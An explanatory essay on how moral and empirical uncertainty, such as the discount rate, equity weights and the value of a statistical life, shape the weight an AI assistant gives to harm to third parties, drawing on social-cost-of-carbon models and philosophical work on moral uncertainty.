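# Moral and empirical uncertainty in the weight an AI gives to harm to others

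## What is an AI's externality weight, and which of its inputs are moral?

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity brings to people who have no part in it. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, imposes a cost on the villages downstream. Whoever decides on such an activity doesn't pay for the damage, so the activity tends to be done too much. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the decider for what others lose. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They define externalities as uncompensated costs that fall on third parties and that prices do not reflect, such as the higher electricity bills of households near data centres.

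An AI assistant can cause externalities by doing what its user wants. Suppose a user wants machine parts delivered quickly and the assistant can book either a plane or a ship. The user gains from the plane, but its extra carbon dioxide harms other people, many of them not yet born. An assistant that takes those people into account has to trade their loss against the user's gain at some rate, and that rate is its externality weight. The weight depends partly on facts, such as how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, and partly on moral choices, such as how much the welfare of people a century from now counts. Whoever builds the assistant will be unsure about both. The standard way to handle uncertainty about the facts is to average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers dispute whether moral uncertainty should be handled the same way.

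### The objective

In its simplest form the assistant's objective is

score = G − w × H

where G is the user's gain in dollars, H is the harm to everyone else and w is the externality weight. The assistant acts if the score is above zero and otherwise leaves things alone. At w = 0 no harm to strangers, however large, would stop it. The unit of w follows from the unit of H. If H counts tonnes of carbon dioxide, w is a price per tonne; if H counts dollars of damage at some future date, w is the number of present dollars that each of those future dollars is worth.

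Researchers have already written objectives of this form. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) minimise the cost to the people an optimizer serves, plus a penalty weight times the harm to outsiders, minus a second weight times any benefit to outsiders. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) used a similar objective in *Be Considerate* for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their agent received its own reward times one "caring coefficient", plus the expected future returns of other agents times another. With the coefficients at 1 and 0, the agent was oblivious to everyone else. In a small grid world where agents share tools, raising the second coefficient made it less selfish. One variant penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for helping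 them, so the form of H also involves a choice. Experiments like these show how a given coefficient affects behaviour but cannot show which coefficient is right.

Developers of commercial assistants mostly give their instructions in words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, instructs Claude to weigh potential harms, including harms to third parties, against benefits. It lists factors to consider, such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it affects, but gives no figures. A system that follows such instructions still makes trade-offs, and its choices over many cases would imply a weight, or at least a range of weights.

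An assistant works for its user, so some people will think it may favour the user somewhat, as a lawyer favours a client. A multiplier for this loyalty would be a normative parameter, meaning a number in a model that expresses a value judgement and that measurement alone could not settle. The examples below set the multiplier to 1, so a dollar lost today by an equally rich stranger cancels a dollar gained by the user. The weight still depends on many other normative parameters.

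### From a tonne of carbon to a price

Climate economists have done a great deal of work on pricing harm to distant strangers, and their central number, the social cost of carbon, is an externality weight for emissions. It is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Kelleher, in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, defines it through a value function V, a rule that gives each possible future path of the world's consumption a number, with higher numbers for better paths. Take the path the world is on. Add one tonne of emissions now, work out the new path, and note how far V falls. Then go back to the original path, remove a dollar of consumption today instead, and again note how far V falls. The social cost of carbon is the first fall divided by the second:

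SCC = [V(baseline) − V(one more tonne)] / [V(baseline) − V(one dollar less)]

Unlike V, the paths are matters of fact. To work out how the tonne changes the path, a modeller has to know how temperature responds to the emission, how much damage the warming does, and how fast the economy will have grown by the time the damage occurs. An assistant must also first know how much its action emits.

Mintz-Woo's *The Ethics of Measuring Climate Change Impacts* counts an input as factual if people could in principle observe it without making a moral judgement. By this generous test, a damage estimate can be badly wrong and still be factual, because enough observation would correct it. The equations behind these estimates, which convert degrees of warming into economic loss, are speculative once temperatures leave the range that humans have lived through. William Nordhaus, who built the standard DICE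 model, called such equations placeholders.

If V were wrong, no amount of observation would correct it. Mintz-Woo's moral inputs include whether a larger population makes the world better, whether a government should count harm to foreigners, and whether animals count at all. But most of the argument has been about two numbers, δ and η.

### The Ramsey formula and the equity weight

Both numbers appear in a formula that goes back to the work of Frank Ramsey in 1928:

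r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, the yearly rate at which a dollar's value falls the later it is consumed. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. And g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the debate, describes g as empirical, though very uncertain, and classes doubts about δ and η as "evaluative uncertainty". Mintz-Woo gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3% for g.

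The formula follows from the value function that most of the field uses, which adds up everyone's welfare after multiplying welfare at time t by e^(−δt). If a person who consumes c has welfare c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln c when η is 1, an extra dollar adds c^(−η) to their welfare. After t years of growth, people consume e^(gt) times as much, so an extra dollar adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today. Time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), so a dollar at time t is worth e^(−(δ+ηg)t) dollars now, which is e^(−rt).

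So the ηg term has nothing to do with time as such. It is there because later people will probably be richer. The same reasoning works between people who are alive together, where it gives the equity weight, a multiplier that counts a dollar lost by a poor person as more than a dollar lost by a rich one:

equity weight = (reference income / victim's income)^η

The reference income is the income of the person whose dollar is the unit of measurement, in this case the user. Heilmann (2017) explains in *Values in Time Discounting* that when η = 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. At η = 2, it would be worth a hundred times as much.

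A higher η can therefore lower or raise the externality weight. It lowers the weight if the victims are richer than the user because they live after a century of growth, and raises it if they are poorer than the user even then. Greaves points out that the basic Ramsey model omits the second effect, since it treats everyone alive at a given time as having the same consumption.

The argument for setting δ to zero is that morality should be impartial across time, so curing a headache does the same good whatever year it happens in. Henry Sidgwick and later Ramsey held this view, and most moral philosophers agree. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that morality lets people give some priority to themselves and those close to them, and that impartiality across time is too demanding. He calculated that, on assumptions that look plausible, a zero rate would require the present generation to save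 over two thirds of its income for the benefit of people who will be richer anyway. Greaves records several answers. One is to raise η, which reduces the required saving without discounting anyone's welfare. Another is that valuing future welfare equally does not oblige anyone to maximise total value. The dispute is unsettled, so a careful designer has reason to be unsure about δ.

### Inputs that are partly measured

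Researchers estimate η from what people do, so it can look like a measurement. Greaves reports a range of 2 to 4 from the insurance people buy. Nicholas Stern found 1.97 in British tax policy for 1973–4, assuming the government meant each taxpayer to give up the same amount of welfare. The same method gives 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. The difference is presumably due to a change in government, not a change in how much a pound is worth to the poor.

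In the standard model, η measures aversion to risk, aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time, and aversion to inequality between generations. Insurance data are evidence about the first, but an assistant weighing a stranger's loss needs the other two. Mintz-Woo argues that how people make trade-offs within their own lives gives no guidance on trade-offs between different people. Kelleher similarly argues against taking either parameter from consumer behaviour, because such behaviour is largely self-interested, whereas the question is what people acting together owe to later generations.

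Data on people's behaviour can't establish whose values should govern the choice of δ. Martin Weitzman, whom Kelleher quotes, accused Stern of philosopher-king judgements about δ and wanted economists to infer the rate from the behaviour of more representative members of society. His worry about a small group of experts is fair, and it would also be fair about a small group of AI developers, but "use the values that people reveal" is itself a claim about whose values should govern. The most sensible use of the data may be the modest one that Greaves suggests: someone who picks an η well outside the observed range should notice that they may be passing a negative judgement on how most people choose.

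A thought experiment by Arthur Okun addresses the moral question directly. In it, £40,000 is taken from someone who has £100,000, three quarters of it is lost in the transfer, and the remaining £10,000 goes to someone who has £20,000. On the utilitarian model, a person who finds the result neither better nor worse than the starting point is committed to an η of about 1.2.

δ, by contrast, looks like a value judgement but can be an empirical estimate. The review of climate economics that Stern led for the British government used a δ of 0.1% a year. Heilmann explains that pure time preference in the review was zero, and the 0.1% stood for the chance that humanity goes extinct. At that rate, there is about a 90% chance that anyone will be alive in a century. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends the idea to any event that comes from outside the model and would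 leave the decision-maker indifferent between the policies under consideration. For example, if an asteroid ends civilisation in 2090, the freight the assistant booked makes no difference to harm in 2100. Discounting for such events is ordinary reasoning about probability, so someone who rejects pure time preference can accept it. Two people who both write "δ = 0.1%" may therefore mean different things, since one may be estimating the risk of extinction while the other gives future harm less weight because it is in the future.

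The last mixed case is the price of a death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists then say that the value of a statistical life in this group is $5 million: the money value put on a set of small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death, which for most people is limited by what they own. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, write the value for one person as

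VSL = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)]

where c is the person's wealth, p the probability of surviving the period, u welfare if the person lives, and v the welfare from leaving the money to heirs. A prime marks the welfare from one extra dollar. The top line is what survival is worth to the person in welfare, and the bottom line is what a dollar is worth to them. Richer people have higher values, partly because they give up less welfare with each dollar they spend.

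Studies can measure what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, but deciding how to apply that figure to other people's deaths requires a moral judgment. A regulator that used each person's own figure would spend more to protect the rich, so almost all governments use one figure for everyone in the country. Hammitt and Treich mention sharp public criticism when values have varied with income or age. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would keep the formula's numerator but not divide it by how much an extra dollar is worth to each person. The resulting value of reducing a risk depends far less on income, and on views that give extra weight to the worse off, it can fall as income rises. All of these approaches could start from the same study of what people will pay. An assistant whose actions affect people in several countries has no single national convention to follow.

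### Two views of one action

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce their subject with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows every morally relevant fact about what the money could do, but she still may not know whether she is obliged to give it away. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, and it can remain even when the relevant facts are known.

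The same thing can happen to an assistant with a discount rate. The following case is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make two views disagree. An action gains the user $110 today and costs other people $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in 100 years. Consumption grows by 1.5% a year and η is 1. The user and the victims each have an average income for their time.

On View A, δ is 0.1%. The discount rate is then 0.1% + 1 × 1.5% = 1.6%, and the harm has a present price of $1,000 × e^(−1.6), or $202. That is more than $110, so the assistant should refuse. On View B, δ is 1.5%. The discount rate is then 3%, the price is $1,000 × e^(−3), or $50, and the assistant should go ahead. In the objective, w is 0.202 on View A and 0.050 on View B. The assistant should refuse if δ is below about 0.7% and go ahead if it is above. Such differences also matter in real cases. Greaves attributes the dispute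 between Stern and Nordhaus over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to their discount rates.

The two views can agree on every fact. If both accept an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, View A contains no time preference and View B contains 1.4 percentage points of it. Suppose the assistant, or its designer, has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.5 in each view. Whether it makes sense to have a credence in a value of δ is controversial.

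Now add an ordinary factual doubt. The harm will be either $500 or $1,500, with equal chances.

| Harm in 100 years | Present price on View A | Present price on View B |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $101 | $25 |
| $1,500 | $303 | $75 |
| Average of the two | $202 | $50 |

On View B the action is worth taking whichever figure is right. On View A it depends on the figure, since $101 is below the user's gain of $110 and $303 is far above it. The assistant should find out which figure is right if it can. Otherwise, the usual practice is to use the average, $202, and refuse.

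This is routine because welfare falls almost in proportion to the loss when the loss is small next to what the victim has. Suppose the whole harm falls on one person who consumes $50,000 a year. With η = 1, a coin-flip between losing $500 and losing $1,500 is as bad for that person as a certain loss of about $1,003. Averaging the dollars gives $1,000, which is close enough. For someone who lives on $2,000 a year, the equivalent certain loss is about $1,134, so averaging the dollars understates the harm too much. Averaging the person's welfare across the two outcomes corrects this, and it still only averages over uncertainty about the facts. Greaves notes that this expected-value approach is standard but has critics, especially where nobody can give reliable probabilities.

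The US government's working group on the social cost of carbon averaged over facts in this way in 2010, on a much larger scale. According to Kelleher, it ran three climate-economy models on five baseline paths, 10,000 times each, drawing the temperature response at random every time. That produced 150,000 streams of future damage. The group discounted all of them at 2.5%, 3% and 5%, averaged the results at each rate, and published a separate figure for each.

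## How much do the moral inputs change the weight, and how have modellers treated them?

The US working group averaged over uncertainty about the climate and the economy but kept its three discount rates separate. Some modellers also average over the rates, so their single price already includes moral disagreement. This matters because the price is very sensitive to δ and η.

### The size of the effect

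The usual example is the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's carbon prices. Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, report that Stern proposed $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide and Nordhaus about $8. Like Greaves, Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to discounting, since Stern and Nordhaus made comparable assumptions about the climate and the size of the damage. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Stern's discount rate averaged 1.4% a year and Nordhaus's baseline rate was 5.5%. A dollar of damage in a century is worth about 25 cents today at the lower rate and less than half a cent at the higher one. The two carbon prices differ by less than that because some of the damage comes much sooner.

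In *Risk Aversion, Time Preference, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Anthoff, Tol and Yohe (2008) varied δ from 0 to 3% and η from 0 to 3 within one model, FUND, which separates their effects in a way that comparing two authors doesn't. Their prices are per tonne of carbon, while Stern's $85 is per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their figures need to be divided by 3.7 before being compared with his.

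They first let η affect only the discount rate. The price was $1,939 with δ and η both at zero, $10 with δ at 1% and η at 1, and slightly negative with δ at 2% and η at 2. It turned negative because a little warming helps the modelled economy at first, and a high discount rate shrinks the later harm to almost nothing. They then gave η its other two roles by drawing the uncertain climate inputs at random over many runs and by adding equity weights. With these added, the price ranged from $9, with δ at 3% and η at 0.9, to $120,977, with δ at 0 and η at 3.

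The top figure, $120,977 per tonne of carbon, comes from the worst runs. When future people are richer than people today, a high η reduces the weight on their losses. But in some runs people end up very poor, and at η = 3 someone with a tenth of the reference income gets an equity weight of 1,000. A small number of runs can then dominate the average, even after Anthoff and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 0.1% of results at each end. No government is likely to charge that much, but both parameter values lie within the ranges that Mintz-Woo gives as usual, so it isn't enough to call the combination eccentric.

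To narrow the range, the three economists looked at which values democratic governments seem to act on. Data on income redistribution in 22 rich democracies gave an η of about 1.5, and data on mortality gave a δ of about 1.1%. Interest and growth rates in 27 countries gave a second, more spread-out distribution. They combined the two and took an average, which came to $206 per tonne of carbon, or about $56 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They offer this as an alternative to imposing their own values, but it is still an average over moral parameters, weighted by how often governments have acted on a value, which may differ from how likely that value is to be right.

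A later study, Tol's *Meta-emulation* (2025), covers many more models. It uses 14,152 published estimates from 446 papers to work out how the whole distribution of prices shifts with the assumptions. Raising δ by one percentage point lowers the median price by $66 per tonne of carbon, and raising η by 1 lowers it by $76. By comparison, the median rises by $20 if 2.5°C of warming costs an extra 1% of world output. The effect of δ is far larger at the top of the distribution, where a one-percentage-point rise lowers the 95th percentile by $329. Tol attributes this to the greater uncertainty of the more distant future, to which a low δ gives more weight.

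### PAGE09: moral parameters in the same draw as the climate

The averaging is easy to see in PAGE09, the successor to the model behind the Stern review's price. In *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model*, Hope (2011) uses triangular probability distributions for nearly all of the model's inputs. The probability density rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The model draws one value for every input, calculates the damage from extra emissions up to 2200, and repeats this 10,000 times. The price is the mean of all the runs.

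These are the five inputs that matter most. The last column gives the change in the price per tonne of carbon dioxide when an input rises by one standard deviation.

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming after 70 years of CO2 rising 1% a year | 1°C | 1.3°C | 2.8°C | +$60 |
| η | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −$30 |
| δ | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | −$30 |
| Half-life of global warming | 10 years | 30 years | 65 years | +$25 |
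| Harm to health and ecosystems at about 3°C, as a share of EU output | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | +$20 |

The mean price is $102 for a tonne emitted in 2009, and 90% of the runs fall between $11 and $273. With every input set to its mean, the price is only about $50. The difference comes from runs in which several inputs take bad values at once, including about 300 in which the extra emissions bring forward a catastrophe such as the loss of an ice sheet. The moral inputs have a similar effect. Hope estimates that fixing δ at Stern's 0.1% would raise the mean to about $170, and fixing it at 2% would lower it to about $30.

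The last row of the table also depends partly on moral judgments. Fleurbaey and colleagues divide the calculation into four steps: projecting the change in climate, identifying its physical consequences, pricing them, and converting future prices into present ones. They call the first two empirical and say that the last two involve ethics. A figure for damage to ecosystems as a share of output belongs partly to the pricing step.

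PAGE09 handles all five rows the same way, although their distributions represent different things. The climate's response to carbon dioxide has one true value, and more observation should narrow its range. The range for δ runs from the value Stern assumed to the one Nordhaus estimated from market data, so it reflects a disagreement between two economists, and better climate measurements won't narrow it.

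The shape of the distribution also matters. In the two-view example, an action gains the user $110 and costs others $1,000 a century from now. If the designer keeps η at 1 and growth at 1.5%, and draws δ from PAGE09's distribution, the average present price of the harm is about $86. The assistant goes ahead, although δ is low enough for refusal in about 22% of the draws. The designer cannot determine the distribution's peak by measurement. Moving it from 1% to 0.1%, while keeping the end points at 0.1% and 2%, raises the average to about $117, and the assistant refuses.

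Hope treats adaptation, such as sea walls and air conditioning, differently. The amount of adaptation results from policy decisions, so PAGE09 represents it with "single choice values rather than probability distributions". In the default settings for the European economy, for example, people eventually adapt completely to the first degree of warming, and adaptation cuts the damage from the next two degrees by 30%. A user can change the setting and rerun the model to see the effect of less adaptation.

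The same reasoning seems to apply to δ. A government that adopts a discount rate is also making a decision, and could try one value, look at the result and then try another. But two points support PAGE09's practice. First, the contrast with adaptation isn't sharp, because adaptation over the next century depends on what millions of other people decide, and a modeller could reasonably be unsure about that. Second, someone choosing δ may be unsure which value is right, so the triangular distribution could represent their own moral uncertainty. Hope's encouragement to users to replace the default distributions with their own fits that reading. However, a user who accepts the default gets a price that depends on someone else's distribution.

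### Probabilities taken from a survey

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent and much larger exercise that takes its probabilities from experts. It collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The mean estimate for emissions around 2020 was $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the median was $39, so a minority of very high estimates pulls the mean up. Discounting accounted for 25% of the explained variance, more than any other factor. Equity weights accounted for only 3%, presumably because few studies use them, but including them more than doubled the estimate on average.

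Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote those studies. In the working paper, the 48 who answered in full thought on average that the mean price in the literature was $60 and that the best estimate would be $142. They attributed $13 of the $82 difference to δ and η, $6 to equity weights and $4 to other ethical approaches. They attributed the largest amount, $16, to the equation that converts warming into damage.

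To correct for this, Moore and colleagues built a synthetic distribution. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages over several hundred decision trees, to predict a study's price from features such as its discount rate and its treatment of tipping points. They then fed it random combinations of features. They sampled whole discount rates, not separate values of δ and η, from an earlier survey of economists, weighting each rate by how many experts favoured it. The survey answers averaged 2.3%, against 3.4% in the published studies. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283, and 90% of it lies between $32 and $874.

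They also drew the structure of the model at random. Each of nine features was switched on or off, with a probability based on how strongly the surveyed authors agreed that including it improves an estimate. This is a reasonable way to pool scientific judgement about a feature such as a better model of the carbon cycle. But equity weighting was also one of the nine, so whether a poor person's dollar counted for more than a rich person's depended on a random draw, with odds set by a few dozen economists whose views on that feature were somewhat polarised.

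One respondent wrote, "I do not think there is a true SCC", because the number depends on value-laden choices such as the discount rate and the monetary value given to a death in a poor country. Another objected to the word "estimate" because nobody can project the damages without making several value judgements. A third answered $200 without considering equity and said they would have answered $500 if they had considered it. If respondents differ over which moral choices the question covers, the average of their answers is hard to interpret.

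The synthetic mean also responds surprisingly weakly to the discount rate, falling from $322 when the rate is held at 1% to $241 at 5%. This is a technical problem with the forest, which can only reweight existing estimates, and few studies combine a given rate with all the other features requested. Tol thinks some of the groups of studies behind the forest are too small. He considers the method less suited to extrapolation and uses regression instead. Substituting the rates of pure time preference favoured in two expert surveys raises his median by $21 or $56 per tonne of carbon, depending on the survey, though he says the exercise does not settle who is right. Germany's environment agency avoids the mixture by publishing separate prices for a δ of 0% and of 1%.

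### Time counts, inequality mostly doesn't

All these exercises carry over modelling choices from the studies they draw on. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examines how 515 studies handled value judgements. In the 2000s, when the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus was fresh, about 60% of studies reported results for several discount rates. More than half of those from 2015 to 2025 used only one. Nearly 40% of the studies from 2000 to 2005 used equity weights, but fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025 did.

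Modellers use η to discount harm to future people, on the ground that they will be richer and a dollar means less to the rich. Most modellers then ignore differences in wealth among people alive in the same year by giving them all the world's average consumption. In some models with separate regions, they get a similar result with "Negishi weights", which cancel the extra value of a dollar in a poor region. When the economy is growing, discounting with η lowers the price of carbon, while using η to give more weight to harm to the poor would almost always raise it. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite one study in which such equity weights multiply the price by eight.

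The usual defence of adding up unweighted dollars is the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a policy as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. On this view, who ends up with the money is a separate issue. Zito Guerriero and colleagues answer with an argument from the economist Amartya Sen: if the winners do pay compensation, everyone gains and the criterion adds nothing, and if they don't, the criterion justifies making some people worse off for the benefit of others. Fleurbaey and colleagues add that separating efficiency from fairness only works if some other policy corrects the inequality. This objection seems decisive for an AI assistant, which has no way to send money to the people harmed by the freight it books and little reason to expect that anyone else will.

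Most of those people live in poorer countries. In Hope's results, which include equity weights, 78% of the extra damage from a tonne falls outside the mainly rich countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate treaty. Only 6.8% falls in the United States, so an assistant that counted only harm to Americans would cut the $102 to about $7.

### The price of a death

The same problem is starker for deaths. Many models of climate damage include deaths from heat and other causes, and multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. A modeller who uses each country's own value puts a higher price on deaths in rich countries. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report calculations by the economist R. Daniel Bressler in which this method counts one death in Ireland as much as 76 in Niger.

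On that basis, Bressler's price of carbon is $237 per tonne. If every death instead gets the same value, based on the average that people worldwide are willing to pay, the price rises 60% to $380. The number of deaths is the same in both calculations, so the increase comes from the moral choice of how to value them.

Equity weights can raise the price much further. Suppose the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, and is $10 million for the user and $1 million for a stranger who earns a tenth as much. With η = 1, the stranger's dollars get a weight of 10, which raises the value of the stranger's life to $10 million, the same as the user's. With η = 2, the weight is 100 and the value is $100 million. The unweighted value and both weighted ones use the same evidence about what the stranger would pay. Bressler finds that equity weighting can multiply the carbon price by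 as much as 50. The multiple also depends on whose income the modeller takes as the reference.

Kaldor–Hicks reasoning supports the country-specific figures because they show how much money would compensate people for the risk, by their own valuation. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that willingness to pay conflates how much someone cares about living longer with how much money they have. They say it may make sense to give less weight to the life of someone who cares less about longevity, but giving less weight to a life because the person is poor seems repugnant. They regard a worldwide average as a rough correction and prefer to weight each person's willingness to pay by what money is worth to that person.

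The US Environmental Protection Agency used the country-specific approach in its 2023 estimates, which allowed differences between countries of a kind that governments avoid within their own borders.

### Official prices in the United States

According to the Cato Institute, the US government priced a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term, and $51 and then $190 under President Biden. The increase from $51 to $190 came with a new model and a cut in the discount rate from 3% to 2%. At 3%, the new model's price is much closer to $51, so the lower rate accounts for most of the increase.

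Officials set the 3% rate in 2003 from the average inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous thirty years, and lowered it after later yields averaged closer to 2%. Neither rate came from an explicit argument about future generations. In effect, officials put a higher price on harm to people in 2100 largely because the US government could borrow at lower interest rates. Bond yields alone don't determine the rate, since Nordhaus has recently started from the same bonds and arrived at 4.5%.

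In January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14154, which directs agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their assessments of regulations. The order describes the figure as logically deficient, poorly supported by evidence and politicised. The Cato Institute agrees that the number depends heavily on subjective assumptions, but thinks the government should make those assumptions visible instead of dropping the number. Leaving carbon damage out of an assessment gives the same answer as pricing it at zero. When Anthoff and colleagues included both climate uncertainty and equity weights, every combination of δ and η they tried gave a price above zero.

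## Can a moral parameter have a probability?

Hope's climate model draws δ from the same kind of triangular distribution it uses for warming. Whether a designer may average over both in the same way depends on what the distribution for δ represents. It could represent at least four things, and they justify different uses.

### Four readings of one distribution

Suppose a designer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the two values of δ in the two-view example, 0.1% and 1.5%. The designer may think that one value of δ is morally correct and be equally confident in the two candidates. If so, the probabilities are credences about a moral truth. The designer then has a reason to study the arguments further, since a good argument could shift the credences, and can sensibly ask whether the assistant should act on an average.

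The same numbers might describe the spread of opinion in a population, such as a survey in which half the economists favour each value. That would help a government looking for a compromise, but it isn't the probability that either half is right, though it is some evidence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about a moral question, each should become less confident. How much less depends on how far they trust each other's judgement, so a modeller can't simply use the survey's percentages as probabilities. Moore and colleagues came close to doing this when they sampled discount rates in proportion to each rate's support among economists.

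If the numbers were a forecast, they would mean that each value has an even chance of being the accepted one in, say, 2050. A company planning a power station could use such a forecast to guess at future carbon taxes, and a developer who expected opinion to move towards a lower δ might avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. The forecast supports adopting the later view today only if later people will be better judges. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor who can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining the moral views she will have reached after sustained reflection. The letter is worth buying because of that reflection, and would be worth much less if her views were going to change through tiredness or social pressure.

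Or the designer may not think there is anything to discover. They have to pick a δ but can't decide, and the numbers they assign reflect how strongly each value attracts them. That is a good reason to try both values and look at the results, but it doesn't justify averaging the two values, because the average may appeal to them less than either one.

The philosophical dispute is mostly about credences in a moral truth: whether anyone can have them, and whether they should affect what one does.

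### Confidence in a moral claim

Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, observes that few people object to talk of a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but many would balk at a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. They have a reason to balk, because a basic moral claim, if it is true at all, seems to be true necessarily and at all times. Several standard meanings of probability then don't allow a figure like 35%. The claim has no long-run frequency, because it isn't true on some occasions and false on others. If probability is objective chance, the claim's probability is 1 or 0. Evidence for the claim is also puzzling if evidence works by ruling out ways the world could have been, since a necessary truth holds in all of them.

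Sepielli prefers to treat the probability of a moral claim as what philosophers of language call an epistemic probability. Someone who says "there is a 70% chance that Caligula went insane because of illness" expresses a degree of confidence without reporting on their own mind, and others can say they are wrong. A simpler option is to treat the probability as just someone's degree of confidence. People clearly do have intermediate degrees of confidence in moral claims, but Sepielli thinks a guide to action needs more than this. A Nazi's great confidence in his moral views, for example, does not excuse what he did.

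Moral claims can become more or less probable in this sense. Suppose that pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several people. One argument against pushing him relies on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable, though not certain, that one ought to push him, since there may be other reasons not to. Arguments about δ work similarly. Arrow calculated that a zero rate would require enormous saving, which counts against zero. The reply that a higher η reduces the saving weakens this argument.

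Sepielli acknowledges that this account still has a gap. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads relative to limited information, but a chance of 1 or 0 relative to all the facts. It isn't obvious what the limited information would be in ethics if people can work out every basic moral truth by thought alone. Sepielli suggests that some of these truths are harder to reach than others but doesn't develop the idea. The lack of exact figures is a smaller problem, since a designer can use a range of credences.

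### The doctor and the chimpanzee

The main argument for letting such credences guide action is an analogy with factual uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. For each condition she has a drug that would cure it completely but kill a patient who has the other. A third drug would almost cure him either way. She should give him the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would do better.

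In the moral version, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. She knows what the drug will do and is certain that welfare should be added up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The table gives the total that matters morally on each view.

| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally |
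|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan knows that, in the ordinary sense, she ought not to split it. Yet doing anything else seems reckless. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there must be another sense of "ought" that takes moral credences into account.

The case is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Susan should average. The averages are 50, 73.5 and 50, so averaging favours splitting, but so does minimising the largest possible shortfall. Splitting falls at most 2 short of the best option, while each of the others could fall 50 short. The case is also easy because both views measure welfare in the same units.

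### Moral uncertainty as model risk

The philosopher Zanetti also draws an analogy with science, but compares moral uncertainty to the risk of relying on a faulty model. A model's equations may have the wrong form, or its parameters may have the wrong values. In climate economics, the form is the rule that adds up everyone's discounted welfare, and δ is one of the parameters.

Zanetti is mainly concerned with the models that philosophers use to put different moral views on one scale. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories on which option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing. The agent also has a credence of 0.01 in a third theory, on which A is worth 9,999 and C is worth nothing. The credence-weighted average is 99.99 for A and 99 for C, so it favours A, although the agent is 99% confident that C is better. Shrinking the third theory's scale by 1% would reverse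 the result, and the scale is a modelling choice. An agent who dislikes model risk could compare the options on several reasonable scales and choose one that does well enough on most of them.

Zanetti also reports an argument from MacAskill and colleagues' book that moral and empirical uncertainty should be treated the same way. Otherwise, a diner unsure about ordering lobster would have reason to work out whether the doubt was about lobster physiology or about the moral importance of animal suffering. Zanetti replies that people torn between moral theories can normally tell that they are. Risk analysts also already treat randomness in the world differently from gaps in knowledge. Scientists have no agreed response to model uncertainty, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often states its confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high". So the comparison with science supports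 caution at least as well as it supports averaging.

### Reporting the answer for each value

A modeller can also run the model at several values of δ and publish every result. Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, note that the word "uncertainty" covers many concepts. Uncertainty may come from incomplete information, as with the US defence budget in 2050, or from disagreement. Dutch official guidance on uncertainty, RIVM/MNP (2003), lists the "value-ladenness of choices" under a separate heading from the level and nature of the uncertainty.

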